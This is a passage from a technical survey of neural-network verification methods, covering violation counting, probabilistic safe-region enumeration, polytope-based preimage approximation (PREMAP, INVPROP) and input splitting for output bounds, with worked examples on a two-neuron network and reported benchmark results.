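Varying one input at a time can miss inputs that change the decision only when they vary together. In the two-neuron network, the point (1, 1) gives y = 2. If only x₁ varies, y = x₁ + 1, which is at least 1. If only x₂ varies, y stays at 2. Both inputs therefore have relevance 0, although setting both to 0 gives y = 0 and changes the decision. A two-dimensional paving would reveal this joint effect.

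### Counting unsafe inputs

An ordinary verifier answers only yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a network with one tiny faulty area from one that fails almost everywhere. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore count the violations.

Their exact method cuts boxes in half as SIVIA does, but replaces the interval tests with a complete verifier, which always finds the right answer if it has enough time. The verifier checks whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input, and the program cuts the box again only if it contains both. The method would classify the box [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] in the two-neuron example without cutting it, because overestimated output ranges don't affect the verifier's answers. Marzari and colleagues round the inputs to a grid to make the count finite. In a two-input example with a spacing of 0.01, 8,951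 of the 10,201 grid points are violations, or 87.7%.

However, each question is itself NP-complete and can take exponential time. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No efficient exact method is known for any #P-complete problem.

The same paper also proposes an approximate method, CountingProVe, which follows a single random path through the tree of boxes. At each step, the program cuts the current box so that sampled violations fall about equally on both sides, then keeps one half at random. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough to count its violations exactly, and multiplying that count by 2ˢ estimates the total.

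The estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven, because each half has the same chance of being kept. It therefore exceeds 2^β times the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The program repeats the procedure t times, divides each estimate by 2^β and keeps the smallest result. This is a valid lower bound on the true count unless all t estimates exceeded 2^β times that count, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and t = 10, that probability is less than one in a thousand.

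### Boxes that are safe with high probability

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduces ε-ProVe, which returns a list of safe boxes and so shows where the safe inputs are, which a count doesn't do. ε-ProVe uses the same loop as SIVIA but tests each box differently. It evaluates the network at n random points in the box and takes the interval from the smallest output to the largest. If all the outputs are acceptable, the box goes on the safe list. If none are, the box goes on the unsafe list. Otherwise, ε-ProVe splits the box.

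Unlike the interval from an inclusion function, the sampled interval can be too small but never too large. Sampling has no dependency effect, and a test takes n ordinary evaluations of the network, regardless of how many inputs the network has. But because the sampled interval can be too small, the program can accept a box containing inputs that violate the output requirement.

The guarantee limits how large those violations can be. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that n random points are all safe is below Rⁿ. Marzari and colleagues used R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, for which this chance is about one in 40 million. The allowance for unsafe inputs is therefore 0.5% of each accepted box. (Their supplement gives it as 0.05%, which doesn't match R = 0.995.)

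In the two-neuron example, the box [0.4999, 1] × [0, 0.4999] contains a thin strip of violations where x₁ is below 0.5. The strip is 0.02% of the box, so 3,500 random points miss it about half the time, and ε-ProVe then accepts the whole box without breaking its guarantee. SIVIA would never accept this box, with any inclusion function. The difference matters if an attacker can choose the inputs, because they could look for the strip.

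The chance of error also grows with the number of boxes tested. Marzari and colleagues allow for the number of boxes on the final lists, but every test could accept a bad box by luck, including tests of boxes that the program later cuts. The total chance of error is at most 0.024% for 10,000 tests and at most 1.2% for half a million.

In practice the method found most of the safe area very quickly:

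| Network | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Reference value | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact count) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampling) | 60.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampling) | 26.9 s |

The exact count for the first network took 234 minutes. Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned for another two-input network. Only two boxes contained violations, which filled less than 0.05% of each box.

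Their theorem also guarantees that the boxes cover a certain share of the safe region, but only if R > 1 − ε^d for d inputs scaled to [0, 1]. With R = 0.995 and 22 inputs, ε would have to be at least 0.78, which is too coarse to halve the range of even one input. The evidence that the method covers most of the safe region therefore comes from the measured shares. The program made at most 18 cuts to reach any box, so each box for the robot still spans the full range of at least four of the 22 inputs.

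The choice of cuts greatly affected the number of boxes. For the aircraft network, cutting a randomly chosen input took over four minutes and produced 22,853 boxes. Cutting where the sampled safe and unsafe points separated best produced the 2,462 boxes in the table. SIVIA could use the same rule, because its proof holds wherever the cuts fall, provided the boxes keep shrinking.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

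Even a few thousand boxes are hard to interpret, and ε-ProVe sometimes produced so many that it ran out of memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, attribute this to its reliance on a single tree of cuts. Their method, RF-ProVe, samples points across the whole region, labels each with the network, and trains many randomized decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the region into boxes differently. RF-ProVe collects the boxes that contain only acceptable points, draws new random points in each, and discards any box in which a new point fails. The remaining boxes can overlap.

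For R = 0.995 and a 0.1% chance of error per box, this check takes about 1,380 points. The program skips the check if a box already contains that many training points. The guarantee is weaker for such a box, because the tree used those same points to form the box, so they are not an independent test.

A method can also propose boxes by sampling and then check them with guaranteed bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses a regression tree to propose where to cut, and CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, to prove boxes safe or unsafe. The program adds up the probabilities of the safe boxes to get a lower limit on the chance that a random input is safe, and subtracts those of the unsafe boxes from 1 to get an upper limit. It stops when the limits differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

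These limits are SIVIA's inner and outer approximations, measured by probability instead of volume. In the two-neuron example with uniformly random inputs, keeping the symbols and cutting the square into sixteen boxes proves that nine boxes are safe and two are unsafe. The probability that an input is safe therefore lies between 0.5625 and 0.875, and its true value is 0.625.

Some uses don't need a proof for each box. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that serve as safety certificates for controlled systems, and searches for states where a certificate violates its own conditions. Training on single counterexamples corrects the certificate only a little at a time, so the method encloses whole regions of violations, with a probabilistic guarantee on how much they cover, and samples training points from them. Because it checks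 each point exactly before using it, a region that is too large only wastes some samples. Violations in regions that the search misses remain uncorrected.

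## Neural preimages built from polytopes

A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces. The faces can slant, so a polytope can exactly follow the edge x₁ + x₂ = 1 in the two-neuron example. Each face comes from a linear inequality, whose solutions form a half-space. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) builds inner approximations from polytopes. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to outer approximations.

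The user supplies a network, a box of inputs, and an output set described by linear inequalities. For example, "class 1 has the highest of four scores" means that y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₃ and y₁ − y₄ must all be at least 0. The program appends these inequalities to the network as one more linear layer, whose outputs are functions g₁, …, g_K of the input. An input is acceptable if every gᵢ is at least 0. The two-neuron example has only one such function, g = y − 1.

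The answer is a union of polytopes that don't overlap, so its volume is the sum of their volumes. The inner approximation should be as large as possible and the outer one as small as possible. For the inner approximation, Marzari and colleagues require the polytopes to fill at least a chosen fraction of the preimage's estimated volume. In their relaxed version, the answer may be wrong with a small probability δ.

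### Exact preimages

A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron's input changes sign, so the acceptable inputs in such a region form a polytope. Matoba and Fleuret compute the whole preimage by splitting the inputs into these regions (*Exact preimages of neural network aircraft collision avoidance systems*, 2020). In the two-neuron example only x₁ − x₂ changes sign, so there are two regions, one on each side of the diagonal. Their acceptable parts have areas of 0.375 and 0.25.

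Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the exact method can take time exponential in n. Twenty neurons allow up to about a million patterns, and 128 allow up to about 3 × 10³⁸.

However, many patterns never occur. A single layer of 20 neurons divides a two-dimensional input region into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the exact method took about 53 minutes on a network of this size. Handling 211 polygons shouldn't take that long, so the time is probably due more to the program they used than to exponential growth. Exponential growth is still an obstacle for larger networks, and the exact method could not handle any of the controllers described below, which have at least 128 neurons.

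### A polytope from a linear bound

The approximate methods use linear relaxation, which replaces the network on a region by linear functions that bound it from below and above. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then relu(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then relu(z) = 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The program starts from the output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.

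On the whole square [0, 1] × [0, 1], x₁ + x₂ is never negative, but x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The network therefore satisfies

x₁ + x₂ + α(x₁ − x₂) ≤ y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The lower bound gives the inner approximation, because y must be at least 1 wherever the lower bound is. With α = 0, the inner approximation is the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which covers an area of 0.5 within the square. The upper bound gives the outer approximation, because it must be at least 1 wherever y is. This is the half-space 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which covers about 0.833. For several requirements, the program intersects their half-spaces with each other and with the box.

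The program therefore bounds the area between 0.5 and 0.833 before making any cut. The true area is 0.625. Interval bound propagation on the same square gives y in [0, 3], which is too wide to show that the square lies entirely inside or entirely outside the preimage.

Cutting the square into quarters makes the inner approximation exact. On [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1], x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so the network equals x₁ + x₂ and the requirement is exactly the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which gives a triangle of area 0.125. The lower bound also proves that the two right-hand quarters, each of area 0.25, contain only solutions. Together, the three pieces cover the full solution area of 0.625, whereas boxes as small as 1/32 covered only 0.617.

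Two pieces are enough if the program chooses α well. Suppose it cuts only at x₁ = 0.5. In the right half, α = 1 gives 2x₁ ≥ 1, which holds throughout that half. In the left half, α = 0 gives the triangle again.

### The refinement loop

For larger networks, the program has to find good cuts and good values of α itself. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute linear bounds on each new region and turn them into a polytope.
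2. Draw random points in the region and estimate the volume that the polytope gets wrong. For an inner approximation, this is the share of points that are acceptable but lie outside the polytope, multiplied by the region's volume.
3. Choose the region where this missing volume is largest.
4. Cut it in two, either halfway along one input or where a neuron's input changes sign.
5. Tune the bounds on both parts and compute their polytopes.

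It stops when the estimated volume reaches a target or the number of iterations reaches a limit. The user can also stop it at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

In ablation tests by Zhang and colleagues, choosing the region by missing volume required 78.7% fewer polytopes on average than choosing it at random.

It is less clear which input to cut. SIVIA cuts the longest side. The 2023 method instead tries every input and keeps the cut that gives the largest total polytope volume. This reduced the average number of polytopes from 91 to 52 but raised the average time from 46 to 60 seconds, because the trial cuts take time. Early on, the inner polytopes are often empty, so every cut scores zero and the trials give no guidance. PREMAP therefore also measures how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the controllers, this change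 reduced the number of polytopes by another 43.6% and the time by 51% for inner approximations.

### Splitting on a neuron

ReLU splitting cuts where a neuron's input changes sign. On each side of the cut, the program can replace the neuron's relaxation with the exact function, z or 0. In the two-neuron example, a cut along x₁ = x₂ makes the network linear on both sides, so the inner and outer approximations become exact. After the cut at x₁ = 0.5, the outer approximation still has an area of 0.75.

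To split on a ReLU, PREMAP picks the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. When the network has only a few inputs, splitting an input usually works better, because one split can make several neurons stable. On one small region for an aircraft controller, input splitting needed 2 polytopes and ReLU splitting needed 226. But for an image with 784 pixels, trying every input takes too much memory, so ReLU splitting is the practical choice.

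With ReLU splitting in a deep network, if neurons in earlier layers are still unstable, z is not a linear function of the inputs, and the boundary between the two parts has bends. The program can get a safe inner polytope for z ≥ 0 by requiring a linear lower bound on z to be at least 0, and one for z < 0 by requiring a linear upper bound on z to be negative. Neither polytope covers the strip between them.

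Any plane between the two bounds keeps the polytopes from overlapping, and Zhang and colleagues state that any such plane is a valid cut. However, such a cut isn't safe in general. Suppose g = 1 − relu(z), and a polytope for z < 0 also contains an input where z = 2. The program replaces relu(z) with 0, gets g = 1 and accepts the input, although the true value is −1.

### Tuning the bounds

The value of α can affect the accepted area as much as the cut does. In the right half of the square, the accepted area would have been only 0.375 with α = 0, compared with 0.5 with α = 1. In a larger network, the program adjusts α for every unstable neuron by following the gradient of the estimated volume.

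The number of sampled points inside a polytope changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each point's count of 0 or 1 by

σ(−log Σ exp(−g̲ᵢ(x))), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where g̲ᵢ is the linear lower bound on gᵢ. The logarithm is a smooth version of the smallest g̲ᵢ, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as that value goes from negative to positive.

After ReLU splits, PREMAP adds a second set of adjustable numbers, called Lagrange multipliers. On the side where z ≤ 0, it may add βz to a lower bound for any multiplier β ≥ 0, because βz is never positive there. This loosens the bound at that layer but also changes the coefficients carried back through earlier layers, so a good choice of β can make the final bound tighter overall.

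### Proofs and estimates

Sampling doesn't affect the correctness of the polytopes, though unlucky samples can lead to poor cuts or poor values of α. If the linear bounds are valid, every point of the inner approximation is acceptable, and the outer approximation contains every acceptable point of the input box.

The reported coverage, however, is an estimate. It is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage, and at least the second volume is estimated by sampling. In an example with images of handwritten digits, every pixel could change by up to 0.04. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won a 2022 competition, gave no answer after 267 seconds. The preimage method returned two polytopes in three seconds with an estimated coverage of 100%, but this estimate does not prove that they cover the whole preimage.

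This doesn't prove that the network classifies every such image correctly, because the random points can all miss a small set of misclassified images. But the two polytopes give a large set of images that are certainly safe, which the verifier did not provide.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a cut never reduces the volume of the inner approximation as long as the program doesn't tune the bounds. Tuning removes this guarantee because it relies on an estimated volume, and a gradient step can make the approximation worse. They tune the bounds anyway because it usually helps considerably.

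### Results on small networks and controllers

Zhang and colleagues first compared their method with exact computation on two small tasks. In the first, a network assigns a position to one of four parking lots. In the second, networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The figures are averages over the four lots and over nine aircraft networks, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Task | Exact method | 2023 method |
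| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking, 2 inputs | 13 polytopes, 53 minutes | 4 polytopes, 0.7 s, 93.7% covered |
| Aircraft, 4 inputs (one fixed) | 131 polytopes, 106 minutes | 12 polytopes, 11.3 s, 91.0% covered |

Having fewer polytopes may be as useful as saving time, since people and later programs have to work with them. There are fewer partly because they leave out the last 6% to 9% of the preimage.

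The next table gives PREMAP's results on three controllers, which balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and guide an aircraft to join another. Each row uses the largest input region tested. The program stopped when it reached its target coverage, 75% from inside or 125% from outside, so figures close to these targets don't show the best it could do.

| Task | Inputs | Neurons | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
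| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole | 4 | 128 | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 124.6%, 11 s |
| Landing | 8 | 128 | 97 polytopes, 75.1%, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 124.9%, 72 s |
| Aircraft joining | 8 | 512 | 677 polytopes, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 124.4%, 42 s |

The 2023 method reached only 57.6% on the aircraft-joining task, with 1,002 polytopes in 21 minutes. But the two papers use different input regions for these tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the newer algorithm.

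### Results on images

For images, the program starts from one picture of a digit and looks for changes to it that leave the classification correct. The network has six layers of 100 neurons, and the program splits on neurons. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for inner approximations without and with the Lagrange multipliers:

| Permitted change | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
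| Every pixel, by up to 0.07 | 247 polytopes, 75.2%, 131 s | 40 polytopes, 75.6%, 29 s |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.09 | 733 polytopes, 16.5%, 507 s | 563 polytopes, 75.1%, 366 s |
| 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 678 polytopes, 38.2%, 456 s | 678 polytopes, 42.7%, 514 s |
| 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 956 polytopes, 3.3%, 489 s | 954 polytopes, 21.4%, 677 s |

The number of inputs that vary does not predict difficulty well here. The 4 × 4 patch varies only 16 pixels, but it was harder than letting all 784 pixels change by up to 0.07, with or without the multipliers. Each pixel in the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, which makes many more neurons unstable, and the program has to split on them.

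For outer approximations, the multipliers made almost no difference because the program left nearly all of them close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the estimated volume hardly changes when the multipliers vary near zero, so the gradient is too small to guide the optimization.

### INVPROP and interpolants

Two earlier methods also avoid computing the exact preimage. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) uses interpolants. If two logical formulas contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share. It can therefore serve as a simpler description of a set that is hard to write out exactly. According to Zhang and colleagues, finding the interpolants for a network can still take time exponential in the number of hidden neurons.

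*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which computes outer approximations. One intended use is finding the states from which a system controlled by a network can reach a target. INVPROP uses the output requirement to narrow the ranges of the neurons inside the network, much as forward-backward propagation does for a formula, and the narrower ranges give tighter relaxations. However, the work of refining every layer this way grows quadratically with the number of layers, while PREMAP's work grows linearly.

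A user can get an inner approximation from INVPROP by using polytopes to enclose the inputs that violate each requirement, then removing these polytopes from the input box. A separator's inner contractor uses the same idea. The inner approximation is what remains of the box, so it isn't a list of polytopes.

On the parking task, INVPROP was slightly faster than PREMAP for outer approximations and slightly tighter. On the controllers, Zhang and colleagues tested a later version of INVPROP:

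| Task | INVPROP, inner | PREMAP, inner | INVPROP, outer | PREMAP, outer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole | 76.0%, 20 s | 76.6%, 13 s | 111.9%, 225 s | 124.2%, 6 s |
| Landing | 75.6%, 325 s | 75.9%, 8 s | 137.8%, 358 s | 124.7%, 50 s |
| Aircraft joining | 44.1%, 361 s | 76.5%, 13 s | 187.6%, 361 s | 123.2%, 9 s |

They conclude that PREMAP was more precise than INVPROP on all three controllers. However, INVPROP's outer approximation for the pole was tighter, though it took almost 40 times as long to compute. They attribute PREMAP's advantage to its choice of regions and cuts, and suggest combining these with INVPROP's narrower ranges.

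### PREMAP2

Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, have many more unstable neurons than the networks above. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* extends the method to them with a program called PREMAP2.

One of PREMAP2's changes resembles a contractor. After splitting on a neuron, it propagates the new condition back through the network to narrow the ranges of earlier neurons and of the inputs. In the two-neuron example, suppose the region is [0, 0.5] × [0, 1] and the program takes the side where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Since x₁ is at most 0.5, x₂ must be too, so the program can halve the range of x₂.

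PREMAP2 also changes how neurons are chosen for splitting. It combines four scores that measure how loose a neuron's relaxation is, whereas PREMAP favors splits that divide the samples evenly, which doesn't measure how much a split will tighten the bounds. In experiments with different weightings, looseness scores were associated with faster progress and PREMAP's rule with slower progress.

According to the same paper, PREMAP divides one set of samples at every cut. If it starts with 10,000 points, a region has only about ten left after ten even cuts, which is too few for a good estimate. PREMAP2 draws new points when a region has too few, and it also gives confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 points, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

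Users can weight some inputs more than others, so that coverage measures probability instead of volume. This avoids the weakness of the domain-of-validity measure G, which weights all inputs equally. However, the program needs many more samples if a few points have most of the weight.

The paper reports that PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks. Both programs split on neurons in that comparison, but PREMAP does better on some of these tasks when it splits on inputs, so the improvement over PREMAP's best setting may be smaller. For patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on colour images, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases within ten minutes as PREMAP did.

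### Certifying a share of the inputs

Quantitative verification means checking whether at least a given share p of the inputs in a region satisfies a requirement. An inner approximation lies inside the preimage, so the property holds if the approximation fills at least a share p of the region. In the two-neuron example, the three polytopes fill 62.5% of the square, which proves the property for p = 0.6.

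Because a volume estimated by sampling is not a proof, Zhang and colleagues also compute the exact volume of the polytopes. This takes much longer, so they do it only once the estimate has reached p. For the parking network, they used two polytopes to prove that at least 95% of the positions in the first lot receive the correct label. For an aircraft network, they used six polytopes to prove in 5.6 seconds that it gives the correct advice for at least 90% of a set of situations in which the aircraft are in no danger of colliding.

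The algorithm in *PREMAP* checks only the estimated volume, but the proof of its correctness assumes the exact volume. This matters when a result is close to the required share. Zhang and colleagues report a share of 90.0% for both the pole and landing controllers, and the requirement was 90%. If these figures are estimates from 10,000 points, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, and the true share could be slightly below the requirement.

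With ReLU splitting, the algorithm can also disprove the property. Once it has split on every unstable neuron, the polytopes equal the exact preimage, so if their volume is still too small, the property is false. This can take exponentially many splits, but an outer approximation can sometimes disprove the property much sooner. In the two-neuron example, the first upper bound shows that at most 83.4% of the square is acceptable, so the property is false for p = 0.9 and the program doesn't need to make any cuts.

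### When the network stands in for something else

All these methods describe the inputs that the network accepts. If the network is only a model of some physical quantity, the user may care more about the quantity itself. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves a simple relation between the two. Suppose the model F differs from the true function f by at most e at every input. Then for any level c,

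{x : f(x) ≤ c − e} ⊆ {x : F(x) ≤ c} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≤ c + e}.

The proof only adds or subtracts e, so it also works for requirements of the form f(x) ≥ c. Suppose the two-neuron network predicts a quantity to within 0.1 over the whole square, and the quantity must be at least 1. The requirement certainly holds where the network's output is at least 1.1, an area of about 0.551, and can hold only where the output is at least 0.9, an area of about 0.696. More splitting does not narrow this gap, because it comes from the model's error. In practice, the hard part is proving a bound on that error at every input, including those far from the training data.

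### Compared with SIVIA

When a set has slanted boundaries, describing it takes far fewer polytopes than boxes, but boxes are easier to work with. The volume of a box is the product of its sides, and SIVIA's binary tree makes it easy to intersect or merge two solution sets. Intersecting two lists of polytopes may require comparing every pair, and checking whether even one intersection is empty requires solving a linear program. Checking whether a polytope contains a given input is simple, since it only requires evaluating the polytope's inequalities.

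SIVIA keeps cutting until every undecided box is narrower than ε, however small the box's volume. PREMAP stops when its estimated coverage reaches a target. If no sample falls in a small region of solutions, nothing triggers a cut there, and the inner approximation may never include the region, though the outer approximation still does. SIVIA also produces both approximations in one run, whereas PREMAP computes them separately.

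ReLU splitting reaches the exact preimage after finitely many cuts, if the program has the resources to make them all, whereas SIVIA usually only approaches it. With input splitting, the error of a neuron's relaxation is at most u − l, which goes to zero as the box shrinks. The earlier convergence argument for SIVIA then applies, provided the program eventually cuts every unfinished region.

SIVIA's guarantee holds on a real computer because interval arithmetic rounds outward. Zhang and colleagues' proofs treat the arithmetic as exact, and neither of their papers describes outward rounding. If rounding shifts the edge x₁ + x₂ = 1 by even 10⁻⁷, the inner polytope contains a thin strip of unacceptable inputs. One remedy is to require the lower bound to exceed a small margin instead of 0, and to prove that the margin is larger than the total rounding error.

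SIVIA needs only an inclusion function, so it works on robot models and sonar simulators as well as networks, and the output set Y can have any shape. PREMAP needs a network whose activation functions have linear bounds and an output set defined by linear inequalities. If the output set is a union of polytopes, for example from an earlier inversion, the user has to run PREMAP once for each polytope.

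## Splitting the input region to bound a network's output

Many safety questions about neural networks concern the outputs a network can produce from a given region of inputs, which is the reverse of set inversion. The usual method cuts the region into boxes, computes guaranteed output bounds for each box and takes the union of these bounds, which contains the image of the whole region. ImageSp does this for the states of a moving system, but it cuts every box to the same fineness. The methods below try to cut only where it helps.

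A verifier needs less than the whole output set. It only has to show that no box can produce an unacceptable output. The three tasks compare as follows:

| | Bounding the output | Verifying a requirement | Set inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the program keeps | a set containing every output | a single verdict | labelled boxes of inputs |
| When it cuts a box | the box's bounds make the overall bound too loose | the bounds include an unacceptable output | the bounds include acceptable and unacceptable outputs |
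| When it stops | the overall bound is tight enough, or time runs out | every box has passed, or one has failed | every undecided box has reached the tolerance |

### Bounding the two-neuron network

The network y = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) has a largest output of 2 on the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation overestimates this maximum, by less as the boxes shrink:

| Width of boxes | Number of boxes | Upper bound on y |
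| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 2.25 |

In general, the bound is 2 + w for boxes of width w. The largest bounds come from boxes along the edge x₁ = 1. If x₂ runs from c to c + w in such a box, the first neuron is at most 1 + c + w and the second is at most 1 − c, so the bound on their sum is 2 + w.

The width of the box in x₁ doesn't appear in this sum, so splitting along x₁ doesn't tighten the bound. Four horizontal strips, each 1/4 high and spanning the full range of x₁, also give 2.25. Similarly, 32 strips of height 1/32 give the same bound as 1,024 squares of side 1/32.

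Suppose the user only wants to prove that y ≤ 2.6. One cut at x₂ = 0.5 is enough, because the bound is then 2.5 on both halves. SIVIA's rule for ties would cut x₁ first. This lowers the bound to 2 on the left half but leaves it at 3 on the right, so the program has to cut again.

Outputs in the left half can't exceed 2, so a program looking for the maximum never has to return to it. To find the inputs with y ≥ 1, however, SIVIA has to keep splitting the left half, because the edge x₁ + x₂ = 1 runs through it.

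### Which boxes to cut

A uniform grid must be as fine everywhere as the most difficult part of the input region requires. Xiang, Tran and Johnson instead split a box only if its output bounds overlap the unsafe region (*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, 2018). They tested this on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Both inputs ranged over [−5, 5], and an output was unsafe if both of its values were at least 1.

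Their program proved the network safe with 4,095 boxes in 21 seconds. Their earlier method, which used a uniform grid, needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds. For a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm, the program needed 15 boxes and the earlier method needed 729.

They also proved that changing a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of a digit image by up to 0.5 per pixel could not change the image's classification. This took 512 cuts, about as many as it takes to halve the range of each of the nine pixels once. Halving each range once for a 4 × 4 patch would take about 65,000 cuts.

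Random samples can guide the cuts when the user wants output bounds and has no requirement to check. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, build on a method that evaluates the network at random inputs and draws the smallest box around the outputs. If the output bounds for an input box lie within this sampled range, cutting the input box further can't improve the result. Their greedy version cuts the input box whose output bounds extend farthest beyond the sampled range.

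Suppose the samples for the two-neuron network cover [0, 2]. After a cut at x₁ = 0.5, the left half has bounds [0, 2], which the samples already cover, so it needs no more cuts. The right half has bounds [0.5, 3] and is cut next. The samples only guide the cuts. The final result includes the guaranteed bounds of every box, so unlucky samples can make it looser but not wrong.

Everett and colleagues compared the greedy rule with the older one, which takes boxes from a stack. They computed the bounds for both rules with CROWN's linear relaxation. The table gives the error of the computed output box after up to 100 bound computations, averaged over ten random networks.

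| Network | No cuts | Older rule | Greedy rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | 3.29 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | 242,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | 4 billion | 817 | 552 |

The greedy rule was better on the two harder networks but four times worse on the small one. If the large errors in the last row measure excess volume, as in the paper's other experiments, an error of 552 in ten output dimensions means that each side of the output box is only about 1.9 times as long as it should be.

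The choice of bounding method affected the error more than the choice of cuts. On the deep network, interval bound propagation had an error of 267 million even with greedy cuts, about a thousand times that of CROWN without cuts.

Loose bounds can also make a robot too cautious. In one simulation by Everett and colleagues, a robot knew another robot's position only to within 0.5 metres and chose its moves by their worst-case scores. With CROWN-type bounds alone, it took nine seconds to reach its goal. With bounds tightened by greedy cuts, it took seven seconds, still without a collision.

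### Which input to cut

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that splits the interval of the input with the greatest influence on the output. It measures an input's influence by multiplying the width of its interval by the largest possible slope of the output with respect to that input. ReluVal also keeps the inputs as symbols for as long as it can, and replaces a neuron's upper bound with a constant only if the sign of that bound is uncertain.

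On the two-neuron network, the slope with respect to x₁ lies in [1, 2] and the slope with respect to x₂ in [0, 1]. ReluVal's rule would therefore cut x₁, which doesn't lower the upper bound of 3. The rule picks the input that can change the output most, but cutting a different input may reduce the overestimate more.

ReluVal makes up for this by also checking slopes. The slope with respect to x₁ is always positive, so the largest output must occur at x₁ = 1. When ReluVal fixes x₁ at 1, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, and the symbolic expression for the output simplifies to y = (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2. This proves y ≤ 2.6 without any cuts.

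In Wang and colleagues' tests, the influence rule made the search tree only 11% shallower on average than cutting the inputs in turn, but it reduced the running time by up to 96%. This is plausible because each level can double the number of boxes, so saving between four and five levels is enough for a 96% (25-fold) reduction.

"Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals" compares ReluVal with Reluplex, a verifier that uses a logic solver, on 15 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It reports that ReluVal was 200 times faster on average, with individual results ranging from almost no difference to 24,580 times faster. ReluVal also divided the boxes among several processor cores, which is difficult to do with a solver, so part of the speedup may come from the hardware.

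ReluVal rounds its bounds outward, as SIVIA does. Wang and colleagues found that some of the violations Reluplex had reported came from rounding errors, and that two of the networks had no violations.

They also prove that the overestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the program cuts every input's range into N pieces. This makes Nᵈ boxes for d inputs, but the formula in their proof combines only the N boxes along the diagonal.

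### What later tools changed

These speed comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because later verifiers use tighter bounds and often split neurons instead of inputs. If a neuron's sign is uncertain, ReluVal uses a constant upper bound, while CROWN uses a slanted one. On the two-neuron network, the slanted bound from the previous section is at most 2.5 on the whole square, so it proves y ≤ 2.6 without any splitting or slope calculations. Beta-CROWN, from 2021, adds constraints for each split neuron, and PREMAP2 brought neuron splitting to preimages of convolutional networks in 2025.

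Splitting the input region remains useful for networks with few inputs, and the 2026 method for generating probabilistic hulls relies on it. Like Xiang and colleagues' program, the method splits only where the bounds are not enough to determine whether the output meets the requirement.

### Errors that grow over time

When a network controls a machine, its output affects the machine's next state, which becomes the network's next input. Any overestimate of the output range therefore carries over into the next step.

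Suppose the state x becomes x + u at each step, and the controller is the one-neuron network

u = relu(10 − 0.5x) − 10.

For x up to 20 this equals −0.5x, so each step halves x. If x starts in [−1, 1], it lies within ±0.03 of zero after five steps. Interval arithmetic, however, computes u in [−0.5, 0.5] and, because of the dependency effect, the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After five steps its bounds are ±7.6.

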